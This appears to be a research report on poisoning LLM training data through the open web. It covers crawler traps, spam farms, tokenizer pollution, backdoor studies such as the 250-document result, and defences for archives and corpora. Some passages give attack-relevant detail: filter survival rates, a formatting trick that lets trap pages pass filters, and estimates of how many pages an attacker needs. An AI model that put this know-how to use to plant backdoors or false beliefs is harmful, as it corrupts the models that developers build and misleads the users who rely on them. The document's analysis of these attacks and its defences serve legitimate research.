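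*Anti-AI in the Wild* covers three such tools. Nepenthes is a trap that imitates the word patterns of real text, so its phrases sound plausible but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine, another trap, produces little more than titles and links. Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning service that creates a new document for every request. Website owners can set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to it.

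The researchers collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit discussions and kept the eight that users had identified as serving generated content. They then looked up each one in Common Crawl's six releases from January to June 2026 and read the stored pages to confirm what they contained.

| Address | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
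| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The other five had no generated text in the archive. One site blocked AI crawlers, and another needed JavaScript to show its text. A third returned only a "too many requests" error, and a fourth served ordinary blog pages. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent copy of Poison Fountain.

The Nepenthes maze can generate endless pages, but this gained it few extra captures. Its 511 captures average about 85 per release, not much more than the 64 pages Common Crawl took from an average domain in November 2026. In a test on the researchers' own computers, Iocaine produced new addresses faster than a crawler could visit them, and 5,053 were still waiting after 1,500 requests. Only the crawler's own limits can end such a visit, and Common Crawl has strict limits for low-ranked domains.

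The 564 documents are a minimum. The researchers also checked two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer and found another 4,353 distinct documents. They left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data named the sites.

The figure for Poison Fountain is probably even less complete. It covers only the service's own address, but other websites can serve the same kind of text from theirs. Searching the archive for known errors wouldn't find those pages, because every error that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once in 2,000 documents they collected from the service.

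### How filters treated the generated text

Three annotators checked 322 Poison Fountain documents and found at least one error in 68% of them. One news story mentioned a baseball team that doesn't exist. A piece of code was valid but did the opposite of what it should.

The researchers then ran the Poison Fountain code through the filters used for StarCoder2, a model for writing software. The filters kept 93.6% of it, close to the 95.0% they kept of real code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The researchers also checked some of the Poison Fountain code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of it before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The filters examine the form of the code, not whether it works. StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories rather than web pages, so poisoned code would get into that data only if somebody uploaded it to a repository.

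The results for text varied much more. The table shows how much of each kind survived the filters of three open corpora.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary Common Crawl pages did, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters removed an even larger share of real technical documentation. The filters rejected both for their format and didn't detect the errors in the Poison Fountain text.

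Low survival rates for Nepenthes don't mean that filters recognise nonsense. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the pages archived from the blogger's trap, and C4's kept 63.6%. When the researchers rebuilt that trap and varied only the format of its pages, FineWeb's filters kept between 0% and 92% of them, although the text never made sense.

Quality classifiers weren't reliable either. Used alone, DCLM's classifier kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The researchers also tested documents from three published poisoning attacks known to affect models. These passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same documents.

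The researchers traced one page from Common Crawl to FineWeb, a published training corpus. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in 2025, early enough for FineWeb to include them. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages, and found one of them. Its timestamp in FineWeb matches the Common Crawl capture to the second.

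The page describes something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is about the rate expected from the filter tests, in which 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed FineWeb's rules. The researchers didn't train a model on any of this material, and one page of nonsense among more than 443 million documents is unlikely to have had a noticeable effect.

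## What filtering removes, and how many planted pages are enough

The maze page in FineWeb had passed a series of automatic checks, none of which tested whether its text made sense. Most developers of training corpora use similar checks, which remove most of what Common Crawl stores, including much of the spam written for search engines. Well-written false claims are harder to remove because they look like true ones.

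### What each step removes

Developers usually begin by extracting each page's main text, with tools such as Trafilatura (for FineWeb) and Resiliparse (for DCLM and Dolma 3). The extracted text has no working links, so at most the clickable words of a paid link remain, and long lists of links often disappear. In one test, *Anti-AI in the Wild* raised the number of links per page from 5 to 60. FineWeb's filters kept 92% of the pages either way, because the extractor had already discarded the list as navigation. C4's pipeline kept the list in the text, and the share of pages kept fell from 49% to 29%.

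Address blocklists remove pages by their web address alone. *Olmo 3* describes lists of banned words and parts of words, which removed only about 1% of the pool. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small language model built mainly for German, notes that developers commonly apply such lists before extracting text.

A language classifier then estimates which language each page is in. Dolma 3 keeps a page if the classifier gives English a probability above 65% and the text contains at least two very common English words. In Olmo 3's pipeline the English filter removed only 2.5% of the pool, but it ran after other rules had already removed 76%. The order doesn't change which pages survive these filters, so the developers recommend running the slow language step last. Its low figure therefore doesn't mean that the pool had few foreign pages. (The document counts for the same pipeline show a total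 loss of about 85%, so the percentages probably use a different measure.)

Fixed rules about the form of the text do most of the filtering. *From Data to Device* describes two kinds. Line rules delete lines that are mostly numbers or capital letters, that repeat, or that use certain keywords too often. Document rules discard a whole page if it has too few words, an unusual average word length, too few real or common words, or too many bullet points and ellipses.

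Crude search spam breaks several of these rules, because keyword stuffing is repetitive and a page of links has few ordinary sentences. The output of the crawler trap Iocaine resembles such a page. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the FineWeb and DCLM filters kept none of Iocaine's output, and the C4 filters kept 3.8%.

The same rules also discard useful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that one common set of rules would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens on pages about science, code and mathematics. Beam's developers therefore sorted pages by subject and filtered each subject differently. They used no quality classifier on mathematics pages, and they removed code pages that broke the form rules only if the pages also had a low quality score. A false technical manual that FineWeb rejects for its format might get through such a pipeline.

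To remove duplicates, developers usually find near-copies with MinHash. This method gives each document a short numerical fingerprint based on its word sequences and groups documents whose fingerprints largely agree. Developers typically keep one document from each group. The method does little against spammers who have a language model write every article from scratch.

Many pipelines end with a learned quality classifier, and Ostendorff compares several. DCLM uses a fast classifier trained with answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit as its examples of good text. Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers and sorts pages into five quality levels. FineWeb-Edu uses a slower neural network that rates how educational a page is. All of these classifiers score only a page's text, not the links to it or the rank of its host.

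Filters therefore don't penalize a page for coming from a known link farm. Ostendorff cites research from 2007 in which link patterns identified web spam better than page content alone, so developers are ignoring useful evidence.

### A spam farm that passed

With free hosting and fluent text, spammers can get a very large number of pages through filtering. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) found 1,408,437 machine-generated documents from a content farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. The farm used firebaseapp.com and web.app, two domains that give customers free subdomains. It supplied 5.3% of the 26.5 million Slovak documents and, because its pages were long, 12.3% of the words.

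The farm was almost absent before 2022. It peaked in the early 2023 crawl, when it made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents that FineWeb2 kept. Its pages came from 2,851 hosts, with an average of 494 documents per host across all crawls. As with Blogspot, each host shared the link rank of the platform's domain, so the operators had little need to buy links.

The farm's pages had few of the problems that FineWeb2's filters detect. The language classifier identified them as Slovak with an average confidence of 98%, and MinHash found essentially no near-copies among them. Even with stricter thresholds for language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm would have passed.

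A native speaker judged 19 of the farm's documents without seeing where they came from and found 14 defective, mostly because they were junk. In a random sample of 25 documents, 8% were defective. One annotator and 19 documents give only a rough estimate of how much of the farm is junk, but the count of documents on the two domains is exact. FineWeb2 filters with rules and has no learned quality classifier; such a classifier might have removed more. Šuppa and colleagues didn't train a model on the farm, so its effect on a model is unknown.

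Pornographic keyword pages, an older kind of spam, fell from 0.53% of the earlier Slovak documents to 0.06% of those from the eight most recent crawls.

### Spam phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

The clearest sign that search spam reached a large laboratory's data is in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. A developer creates a vocabulary by running a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it occurs very often in the sample.

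*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and was still using for GPT-5 in August 2025. That vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. A panel including specialists in Chinese linguistics and sociology helped the researchers label 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 concern online gambling and 219 pornography. Most of the others are less clear-cut, such as "watch online" and "free video". The older vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens of this length, and DeepSeek-V3's had 17, or 0.17%.

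Most Chinese words have one or two characters, while spam repeats long fixed phrases, so spam is probably over-represented among long tokens. The 46.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of spam in the text.

The researchers estimated the share of polluted text from the number that the program gives each token when it creates it. Common tokens tend to get low numbers. The researchers built vocabularies from open corpora, where they could count every token, and fitted a curve relating a token's number to its frequency. They tested the method on mC4, a multilingual corpus from Common Crawl, and estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted. A direct check gave 2.14%.

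For GPT-4o, the researchers chose the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946. They estimated how often the name occurred in OpenAI's sample and divided that by how much of the text it takes up on pages of this kind. This gave an estimate that such pages made up about 0.5% of the sample. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name became token 181,497, close to its real position. Other rates gave clearly different results.

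Only OpenAI could confirm the 0.5%, which the paper describes both as a share of all the training data and as a share of the Chinese part. The paper's claim that the actress's name occurs 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello" looks wrong, because their token numbers are almost the same and they should be about equally common. Most of the difference seems to come from a formula that weights tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

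GPT-4o's vocabulary also doesn't show what the model later learned from, because OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from a rougher sample of text than it used for training. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones, which it often couldn't repeat. The researchers suggest that the polluted phrases were in the main training data but missing from later stages of training. However, the same failures would occur if OpenAI had filtered out most of the spam after building the vocabulary.

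One news site's page in mC4 was mostly ordinary text, but it had gambling phrases at the top and bottom, one of which appeared 67 times. The spammers who added them probably weren't thinking of AI. Filters that judge whole pages can let such phrases through along with the articles, as they do with planted comments.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The amount of planted text needed depends on its purpose. The smallest well-tested number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

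The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents weren't enough for the attack to succeed.

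Poisoning the largest models took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If this holds for still larger models, adding clean data to a corpus doesn't protect it.

The result doesn't show that 250 pages can change a model's factual answers or recommendations. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the trigger is so rare that nothing else in the training data trains the model to respond to it differently. The largest model was also trained on only 260 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main stage. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments like those Graf and colleagues simulated would contain much less text.

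Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### What survives later training

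In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the effects of poisoning last through later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers do to make assistants helpful and safe.

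| Goal of the attack | Needs a trigger | Persisted at 0.1% | Lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes | Persisted at 0.001% |
| Reveal the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Prefer a product or assert a false fact | No | Yes | Not tested |

The gibberish attack was by far the strongest and affected up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. The attack on safety training failed because the models could not answer harmful requests coherently even before that training, so there was little for it to remove.

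The last attack matters most to an advertiser or a propagandist, because it can affect any user who asks about the subject. The researchers chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and for each wrote 40 training questions, all paired with the answer they wanted. They tested the models on ten new questions per comparison. After later training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

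These documents looked like chat transcripts, and few ordinary web pages do. In Graf and colleagues' similar test, plain text at the same rate no longer affected the largest model after instruction tuning. A rate of 0.1% may therefore not be enough, and nobody has established the lowest rate needed to change a model's beliefs.

More recent work suggests that later training is a less reliable defence against triggers than it seemed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a single run with 2,500 planted documents of ordinary-looking prose among 100 billion tokens. After later training, the trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

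### A rare trigger or a familiar subject

When a backdoor's trigger is rare, every training example that contains it teaches the model the same response, which probably explains why a fixed number of documents was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the planted pages instead claim that one carmaker is better than another, the training data will also contain reviews, forum posts and news stories about both companies. More clean text on the subject should therefore dilute the claim, although none of these experiments varied the amount of competing text in the training data.

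*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many documents it takes to make a model adopt a false fact. The study fine-tuned finished models on synthetic documents that treated an invented fact as true. The models usually began to adopt the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts needed more. The conditions favoured an attacker, because the documents came after the main training and weren't mixed with trillions of other tokens. An invented story about a subject that nobody else covers might need far fewer documents than a false claim about a famous company, but these figures don't show whether it would.

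Filtering also affects the two goals differently. Hundreds of random tokens make a document look odd. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect filters that measure predictability to catch some gibberish, but the open text pipelines tested in *Anti-AI in the Wild* don't include such a filter. A plain claim about a brand looks normal and, unlike random tokens, usually survives rewriting by a language model. So the text that passes filters most easily is likely to need the most copies. Hu and colleagues' result weakens this pattern, since their documents stated the trigger in readable prose.

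### From published pages to the corpus

The number of planted pages that reach a corpus is roughly:

pages in the corpus = pages published × share archived × share kept

Two real sites give rough figures for the share of pages archived. Common Crawl had about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, or roughly 2.5% of what the site had published. The site owner who wrote in Search Engine Journal found 42 of 97 pages, or 43%, in one monthly crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured the share kept after filtering, using fluent text that often contained errors. DCLM's filters kept 0.1%, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. The table combines the archived and kept shares to show how many different pages an attacker would have to publish to get 250 into the corpus.

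| Share archived | With DCLM's filters | With FineWeb's filters | With C4's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10 million | 77,000 | 20,000 |
| 43% | 580,000 | 4,400 | 1,100 |

The highest number is about 9,000 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the filters, but the share archived is less certain. Anyone can run a text through the open filters and measure the result before publishing it. The archive figures come from two sites, neither of which was an experiment. One figure covers a single crawl and the other covers everything archived up to November 2025, and other sites could easily fall outside this range. Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13% for comments doesn't help determine the share archived, because they sampled pages that Common Crawl already had.

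The table probably makes the attack look easier than it is. It treats every page as different text, but deduplication would remove many pages written from one template. It also uses survival rates for readable text, while Souly and colleagues' documents were largely gibberish. A developer may then leave out some of the surviving pages when choosing the final mix, as Olmo 3's developer did with about two-thirds of them.

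Common Crawl's page limits are a poor substitute for a measured share. The 2022 limit of 1,000 addresses per domain would allow 100,000 archived pages from 100 new domains. But Visokay and colleagues found that the median domain in the two lowest tiers had only 9 to 28 pages with a reasonable amount of text, so 100 typical domains would give 900 to 2,800. Small sites often have few pages, so a large planted site could do better, as the spam cluster of 2017 did. Even then, the limit is only a maximum, and the crawler may find and fetch fewer pages. Adding up the limits of successive crawls exaggerates the total even more, because many captures repeat the same pages.

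Changing a model's view of a familiar product could require far more pages. In Olmo 3's main training stage, 0.1% of the tokens would be 5.9 billion, or about 7 million web pages of average length. At the most favourable rates in the table, an attacker would have to publish 32 million pages to get that many into the corpus. If 2.5% of the pages were archived and then went through FineWeb's filters, the attacker would need about 2.2 billion, as many as in Common Crawl's November 2026 release. A share below 0.1% might be enough, especially for an obscure product or in a language with little text online.

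## Defences in the crawler, the archive and the corpus

Several organisations can stop a planted page before a model learns from it. The hosting platform can refuse the page, Common Crawl can skip or label it, and a corpus developer can remove it. Researchers have proposed many more of these defences than they have tested.

### Trusted starting sites

For several years Common Crawl took most of its addresses from organisations it trusted. Nagel (2016), in *how complete is CommonCrawl?*, explained that the crawler did not follow links directly, to avoid too many duplicates and too much spam. Its database held more than 7 billion addresses, mostly donated by the search engine blekko and by Moz, a search marketing company. This approach limited what bought links could achieve, but it left gaps in the crawl. Nagel was answering a user who asked why Common Crawl lacked a page only one click away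 from another.

People can also choose a crawl's starting sites, or seeds, by hand, but this takes a lot of work. Burchell describes turning a list of Arabic domains into seeds for Common Crawl. Researchers had extracted the domains from 80 Common Crawl archives, and a team that included ten native speakers had spent about four months labelling them. Burchell still had to look for domains that no longer had any Arabic content.

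A vetted list adds good sites to the crawl without keeping bad ones out, because the crawler also follows links from everywhere else. To use the list as a defence, Common Crawl would have to take fewer pages from sites that can't be reached by links from the listed ones. TrustRank works on this principle, and it would exclude an isolated link farm. It would do less against the Pravda network, because leading news outlets link to the network's articles, and those links would pass trust to it.

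### Waiting periods and limits per operator

The 2022 limits allowed Common Crawl to take up to 1,000 addresses from a domain it had never seen. It could instead take only a few pages from each new domain at first and raise the limit after some months. Spam sites often disappear quickly, so many would be gone by then.

Carlini and colleagues propose a similar delay for snapshots of Wikipedia. The snapshot program would hold back recent edits and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Alternatively, it could visit articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit. A short delay could work well on Wikipedia, where volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average. Most other sites have no such volunteers, so a delay helps there only if the site vanishes or somebody exposes it in time.

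Attackers could avoid the wait by buying an expired domain or opening a free blog on an old platform. They could also just wait. The Pravda network had moved to its shared domain by June 2024, and Common Crawl began to archive many more of its pages that November, so a three-month wait would have changed little. Honest new sites would enter the archive late, which matters little to a developer whose data is already a year old but more to a researcher who studies current events.

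Another weakness is that Common Crawl counts pages by domain, which a limit per operator would address. Blogspot's millions of independent writers share one domain, while the spam cluster of 2017 had 320,000 domains. If one operator ran that cluster and Common Crawl had known it, a limit of 1,000 pages per operator would have cut the spam pages it fetched from 56 million to 1,000.

The difficulty is recognising the operator, because registration records often hide the owner's name and honest small sites share servers with strangers. Counting by network address wouldn't be reliable either, because the single seller that Le Pochat and colleagues used had sites in hundreds of subnets.

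Corpus developers can apply a cruder limit after the crawl by capping the number of documents they keep from each host. The content farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 had about 1.4 million documents on 2,851 hosts. A cap of 50 per host would have left at most 142,550 of them, about a tenth. The same cap would also reduce an honest newspaper with 10,000 articles to 50.

### Does spam belong in the archive?

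Common Crawl's *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) gave two reasons for leaving spam in the data. People building spam filters need a crawl that contains spam. Automatic filters also sometimes remove honest pages, and Common Crawl lacked the staff to check a filter's accuracy. Common Crawl has since marked the post as obsolete.

Common Crawl's position had changed by 2024, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer. Avoiding spam had become a priority, and it was the only reason staff intervened in the crawl by hand. They were worried that spam wasted the crawler's visits as well as adding poor text. The director described the crawler getting stuck in a network of junk pages that could take up 80% of its activity.

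The argument from 2011 still applied to other unwanted material. The director didn't want to remove hate speech, for example, because a researcher might want to measure how common it is in a certain country.

Baack objects that the same material can make a language model produce harmful output. Common Crawl leaves the filtering to developers, and Baack considers the methods behind several popular filtered versions too simple, because they often target little more than pornography and leftover menu text. The developers of one version, Pile-CC, trained a classifier to prefer text similar to that on pages with enough votes on Reddit. They set its threshold to get a corpus of the size they needed, and other developers reused the result without examining its weaknesses. Baack proposes that AI companies create or support independent organisations to filter Common Crawl openly and keep the results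 up to date.

The case for keeping pages with planted text is strong. Researchers could count the Pravda articles and crawler traps only because Common Crawl had stored them. Baack's objection is strongest when a small developer downloads the data and cannot practically tell which sites are suspect. Labels could help that developer while keeping the evidence available to researchers.

### Labels on hosts

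Common Crawl already has most of what it would need to add labels. Its *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) announced a table with one row for every known host in each crawl. Each row records the host's rank, how many fetches succeeded, how much of the text is in languages other than English, and whether the host appears to turn the crawler away. Users can join other tables to it. Foppiano describes one such addition, which marks the pages that pass GneissWeb, a quality filter from IBM, and sorts pages into subjects such as medicine and education.

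Anyone with a list of spam or propaganda hosts could publish it in the same form, and developers could decide whether to exclude those hosts. A host label would also work on a hijacked university subdomain, because the subdomain has its own row in the table even though it benefits from the university's rank. But a host label couldn't separate a planted comment from the legitimate article above it.

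The GneissWeb labels offer little protection against planted text, because a fluent falsehood can pass. The latest crawl they cover is also from spring 2024, about half a year before Common Crawl began to archive large numbers of English-language Pravda pages. A label for propaganda would need more frequent updates, and somebody would have to handle complaints from sites it marked by mistake.

ISD has instead built a free browser extension that warns readers by changing the colour of Pravda sites and displaying an alert. This could reduce the number of writers who link to the network without knowing what it is. Such links may raise the network's rank at Common Crawl.

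### Audits and removal

DFRLab recommends auditing important archives so that developers can remove harmful material before they train on it. An audit requires a modest amount of computing time. Brandizzi's search for Pravda domains took 1,482 processor hours, which would be about 15 hours on a machine with 100 processor cores.

But both audits started from lists of known domains, so they couldn't find a network that nobody had exposed. Audits can also come too late. DFRLab published its count in April 2026, about 17 months after the sharp rise began, and by then a developer could have trained on several of the affected releases.

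After an audit, Common Crawl could in principle delete the pages. It says it complies with removal requests made in good faith, and it publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* questioned whether Common Crawl removes what publishers ask it to. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that Common Crawl rejected the accusation that it had misled publishers.

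Those requests come from publishers who want to protect their own work. The owner of a planted site has no reason to send one, so Common Crawl would have to act on reports from other people. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded. If Common Crawl deleted the Nepenthes page that entered FineWeb, FineWeb would still contain it.

### Judging a site by its links

Developers of training corpora make little use of links. The pipelines that Ostendorff reviews use domain blocklists and sometimes links shared on social media, but not the web graph. Ostendorff reports that DCLM's developers sorted documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group was better for training than a random sample.

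Links may be more useful for judging whether a site is trustworthy. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, tested this on Common Crawl data from October to December 2024. For each month they built a graph of 45 to 51 million domains with at least a billion links, and attached the text of the sites' pages. They trained models to sort domains into reliable and unreliable. The model that used the links was a graph neural network, which describes each site by combining information from the sites linked with it.

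| What the model used (December 2024) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same answer for every domain) | 53.0% |
| Links | 68.9% |
| Text | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 83.6% |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 85.0% |

Links clearly add information that the text lacks. But about 98% of the 662,575 labelled domains came from collections of phishing and legitimate addresses, and fewer than 5,000 came from lists about misinformation. The 85% therefore mostly measures how well the models recognise phishing, in which a site pretends to be a bank or another trusted service. A model that learned only from the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test, worse than always giving the same answer.

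A second test is more relevant to propaganda. The models predicted expert ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 11,520 news domains. Always guessing the average gave a mean error of 0.167. Most of the improvement on this came from the text. The best text-only model reduced the error to 0.118, and adding links and several months of data reduced it to 0.107.

Judgements based only on links also went out of date quickly. One such model scored 73.0% on the month it was trained on and 47.5% on the next, and another fell from 74.3% to 54.0%. A model that also used text lost only about two points. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the link graph, since only 19% of the links they found were present in all three months.

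Host rankings are much more stable than individual links. Ostendorff compared rankings up to about 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A sudden rise in rank is therefore unusual and might be a better warning sign than the exact pattern of links. This signal would also flag honest sites that suddenly become popular.

An accuracy of 85% is too low for automatic bans, because a model would misclassify almost 7 million of the 45 million domains in the December graph. Developers could more safely use the score to choose sites for human review or to give some sites less weight. Kondrup and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could fool the models by buying links from reliable sites.

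### Comments and changes between crawls

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers prepare a corpus, but tested none of them. One is to recognise comments during text extraction and either delete them or filter them separately. This addresses the main weakness in their simulation, where filters applied to the whole page let a bad comment through because the article was good. Developers would lose honest discussion, including answers and corrections that readers leave below an article. The extractor would also have to recognise many different comment systems.

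Another suggestion is to give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. That is simpler, but it penalises an article for having an open comment form, even if nobody has abused it.

A third defence is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat new comments as a risk. This would also flag legitimate comments, so it could only select material for closer checks. Common Crawl may also leave long gaps between visits to a page that rarely changes, and an attacker's own new page has no earlier copy to compare.

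Comparing crawls might work better for expired domains. If a cycling club's site disappears for several months and comes back as a casino guide in another language, the change is obvious from the stored copies. Honest owners also sometimes change a site completely, so such a change would be a reason to check the site rather than proof of an attack.

### Lists of known sources

Removing known sources by name takes little effort and seldom removes legitimate pages if the list is accurate, but it misses sources that aren't on the list. A blocklist based on the Reddit posts in *Anti-AI in the Wild* would have caught only about 11% of the generated documents that the researchers found in Common Crawl, because most came from two sites that no post had named.

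Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes NewsGuard's warning that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and that its stories also spread through other sites. A blocklist wouldn't catch the new domains or the copies on other sites. It is still worth using, as the developers of TildeOpen did, because it removes the well-known sources.

### What platforms can do

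Platforms have information that neither Common Crawl nor a corpus developer gets, such as which account posted a text and when. Graf and colleagues recommend that website operators require commenters to log in, limit how often they can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so safer WordPress defaults could protect a large part of the web.

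These measures work best against simple comment bots. The paid network in *GEOHunter* easily obtained accounts. Its 1,985 analysed accounts published an average of only 235 promotional articles each over several years, so a daily limit strict enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary writers.

Comparing accounts with one another works better. To find the network, the researchers compared accounts using a rule that flagged those with several clients, copied titles or closely timed posts. In a check against 72 hand-labelled accounts, 92.3% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network, and it flagged 92.3% of the network's accounts. If the same error rate applied to all 2,397 Bilibili accounts that the rule flagged, about 185 would not belong to the network. Across the three platforms, the rule also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. A platform would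 therefore need people to review the results before closing accounts.

The network could avoid the rule by using each account for only one client and spreading posts over more days, but it would then need many more accounts, which would raise its costs. Chinese regulators have so far concentrated on individual vendors and articles. In 2026 the country's internet regulator identified malicious marketing aimed at AI answers as a form of data poisoning.

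### The cost to small sites and smaller languages

The easiest defence for Common Crawl would be to take more pages from well-linked sites and fewer from the rest. In Ostendorff's simulation of a crawl limited to a tenth of the pages, visiting hosts in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains, such as .com or .sk, compared with 422 when hosts were visited in random order. Baack notes that Common Crawl's existing preference for well-linked domains already makes communities with little online presence less likely to appear.

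Scoring sites by their links can have the same effect. Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links from their graphs before training any models. The bicycle-brake guide has only one link, from a cycling club, so it would get no score. A developer who kept only sites with good scores would exclude the guide as well as the spam.

Graf and colleagues point out that small languages also have less text to dilute what an attacker plants. The content farm's 1.4 million documents made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents in FineWeb2, but they would be only about one in 6,900 of the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had before their final selection. For the same reason, DFRLab expects Pravda articles to have a clearer effect outside English.

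Favouring well-linked domains would have made the Slovak problem worse, because the farm used two large hosting platforms and many legitimate Slovak sites have few links. Limits per host and checks by native speakers would work better here, although human checks cost more per page in a language with few readers and pages.

Common Crawl wants more material in these languages. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should represent the languages, communities and cultures of the open web. English fell from 46.6% of the dataset's pages in 2022 to roughly 41% by June 2026, according to Burns (2026) in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*. As the share of other languages grows, filters designed for English will protect less of the archive.

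Honest sites that block AI crawlers can also increase planted text's share of the crawl, since propagandists will make sure crawlers can reach their own sites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a count of more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a website security company, who had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Burns warns that the default settings of such services can block crawlers without the site owner noticing.

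### Publishing the ranks and the filters

Almost every measurement of planted text in an archive or a corpus depends on open data, which also gives attackers free feedback. Marketers can already follow their domains' ranks in Common Crawl's public lookup tool, and Burns explains how to see which of their pages Common Crawl has captured. Someone who bought links could use both methods after each crawl to see which purchases had worked.

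Open filters seem to help an attacker who controls the whole page more than one who can only comment on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting comments to suit Dolma 3's filters made no significant difference. For a site owner, small changes may be enough. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of a crawler trap's pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

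Hiding the filters would provide little protection against that trick, because ordinary writers already end their paragraphs with full stops. Google doesn't publish its full ranking method, yet people still buy and sell links to influence its results. Hiding the archive would mainly hurt auditors, since attackers already know which pages they planted.

A compromise is to publish what the crawler collected but withhold the exact settings. Common Crawl already does some of this, publishing its pages, index and ranks but not its full database of candidate addresses or the exact curve for its page limits. It could also wait a few months before publishing new ranks, which would slow the feedback to link buyers. Auditors could still work with the archived pages in the meantime.

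### What the large laboratories disclose

The large AI companies disclose much less. Baack found that OpenAI had released no information about the training data for GPT-4, and neither had Meta for Llama 2. In 2026, DFRLab described Meta's defences only in general terms, as deduplication, filtering and quality scoring, and gave no figures for what they remove. Google's internal document from the 2025 antitrust case concerns publishers' opt-outs, not planted material.

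Anthropic took part in Souly and colleagues' study of backdoors, but the study didn't report how many poisoned documents Anthropic's crawler would collect or how many its filters would remove.

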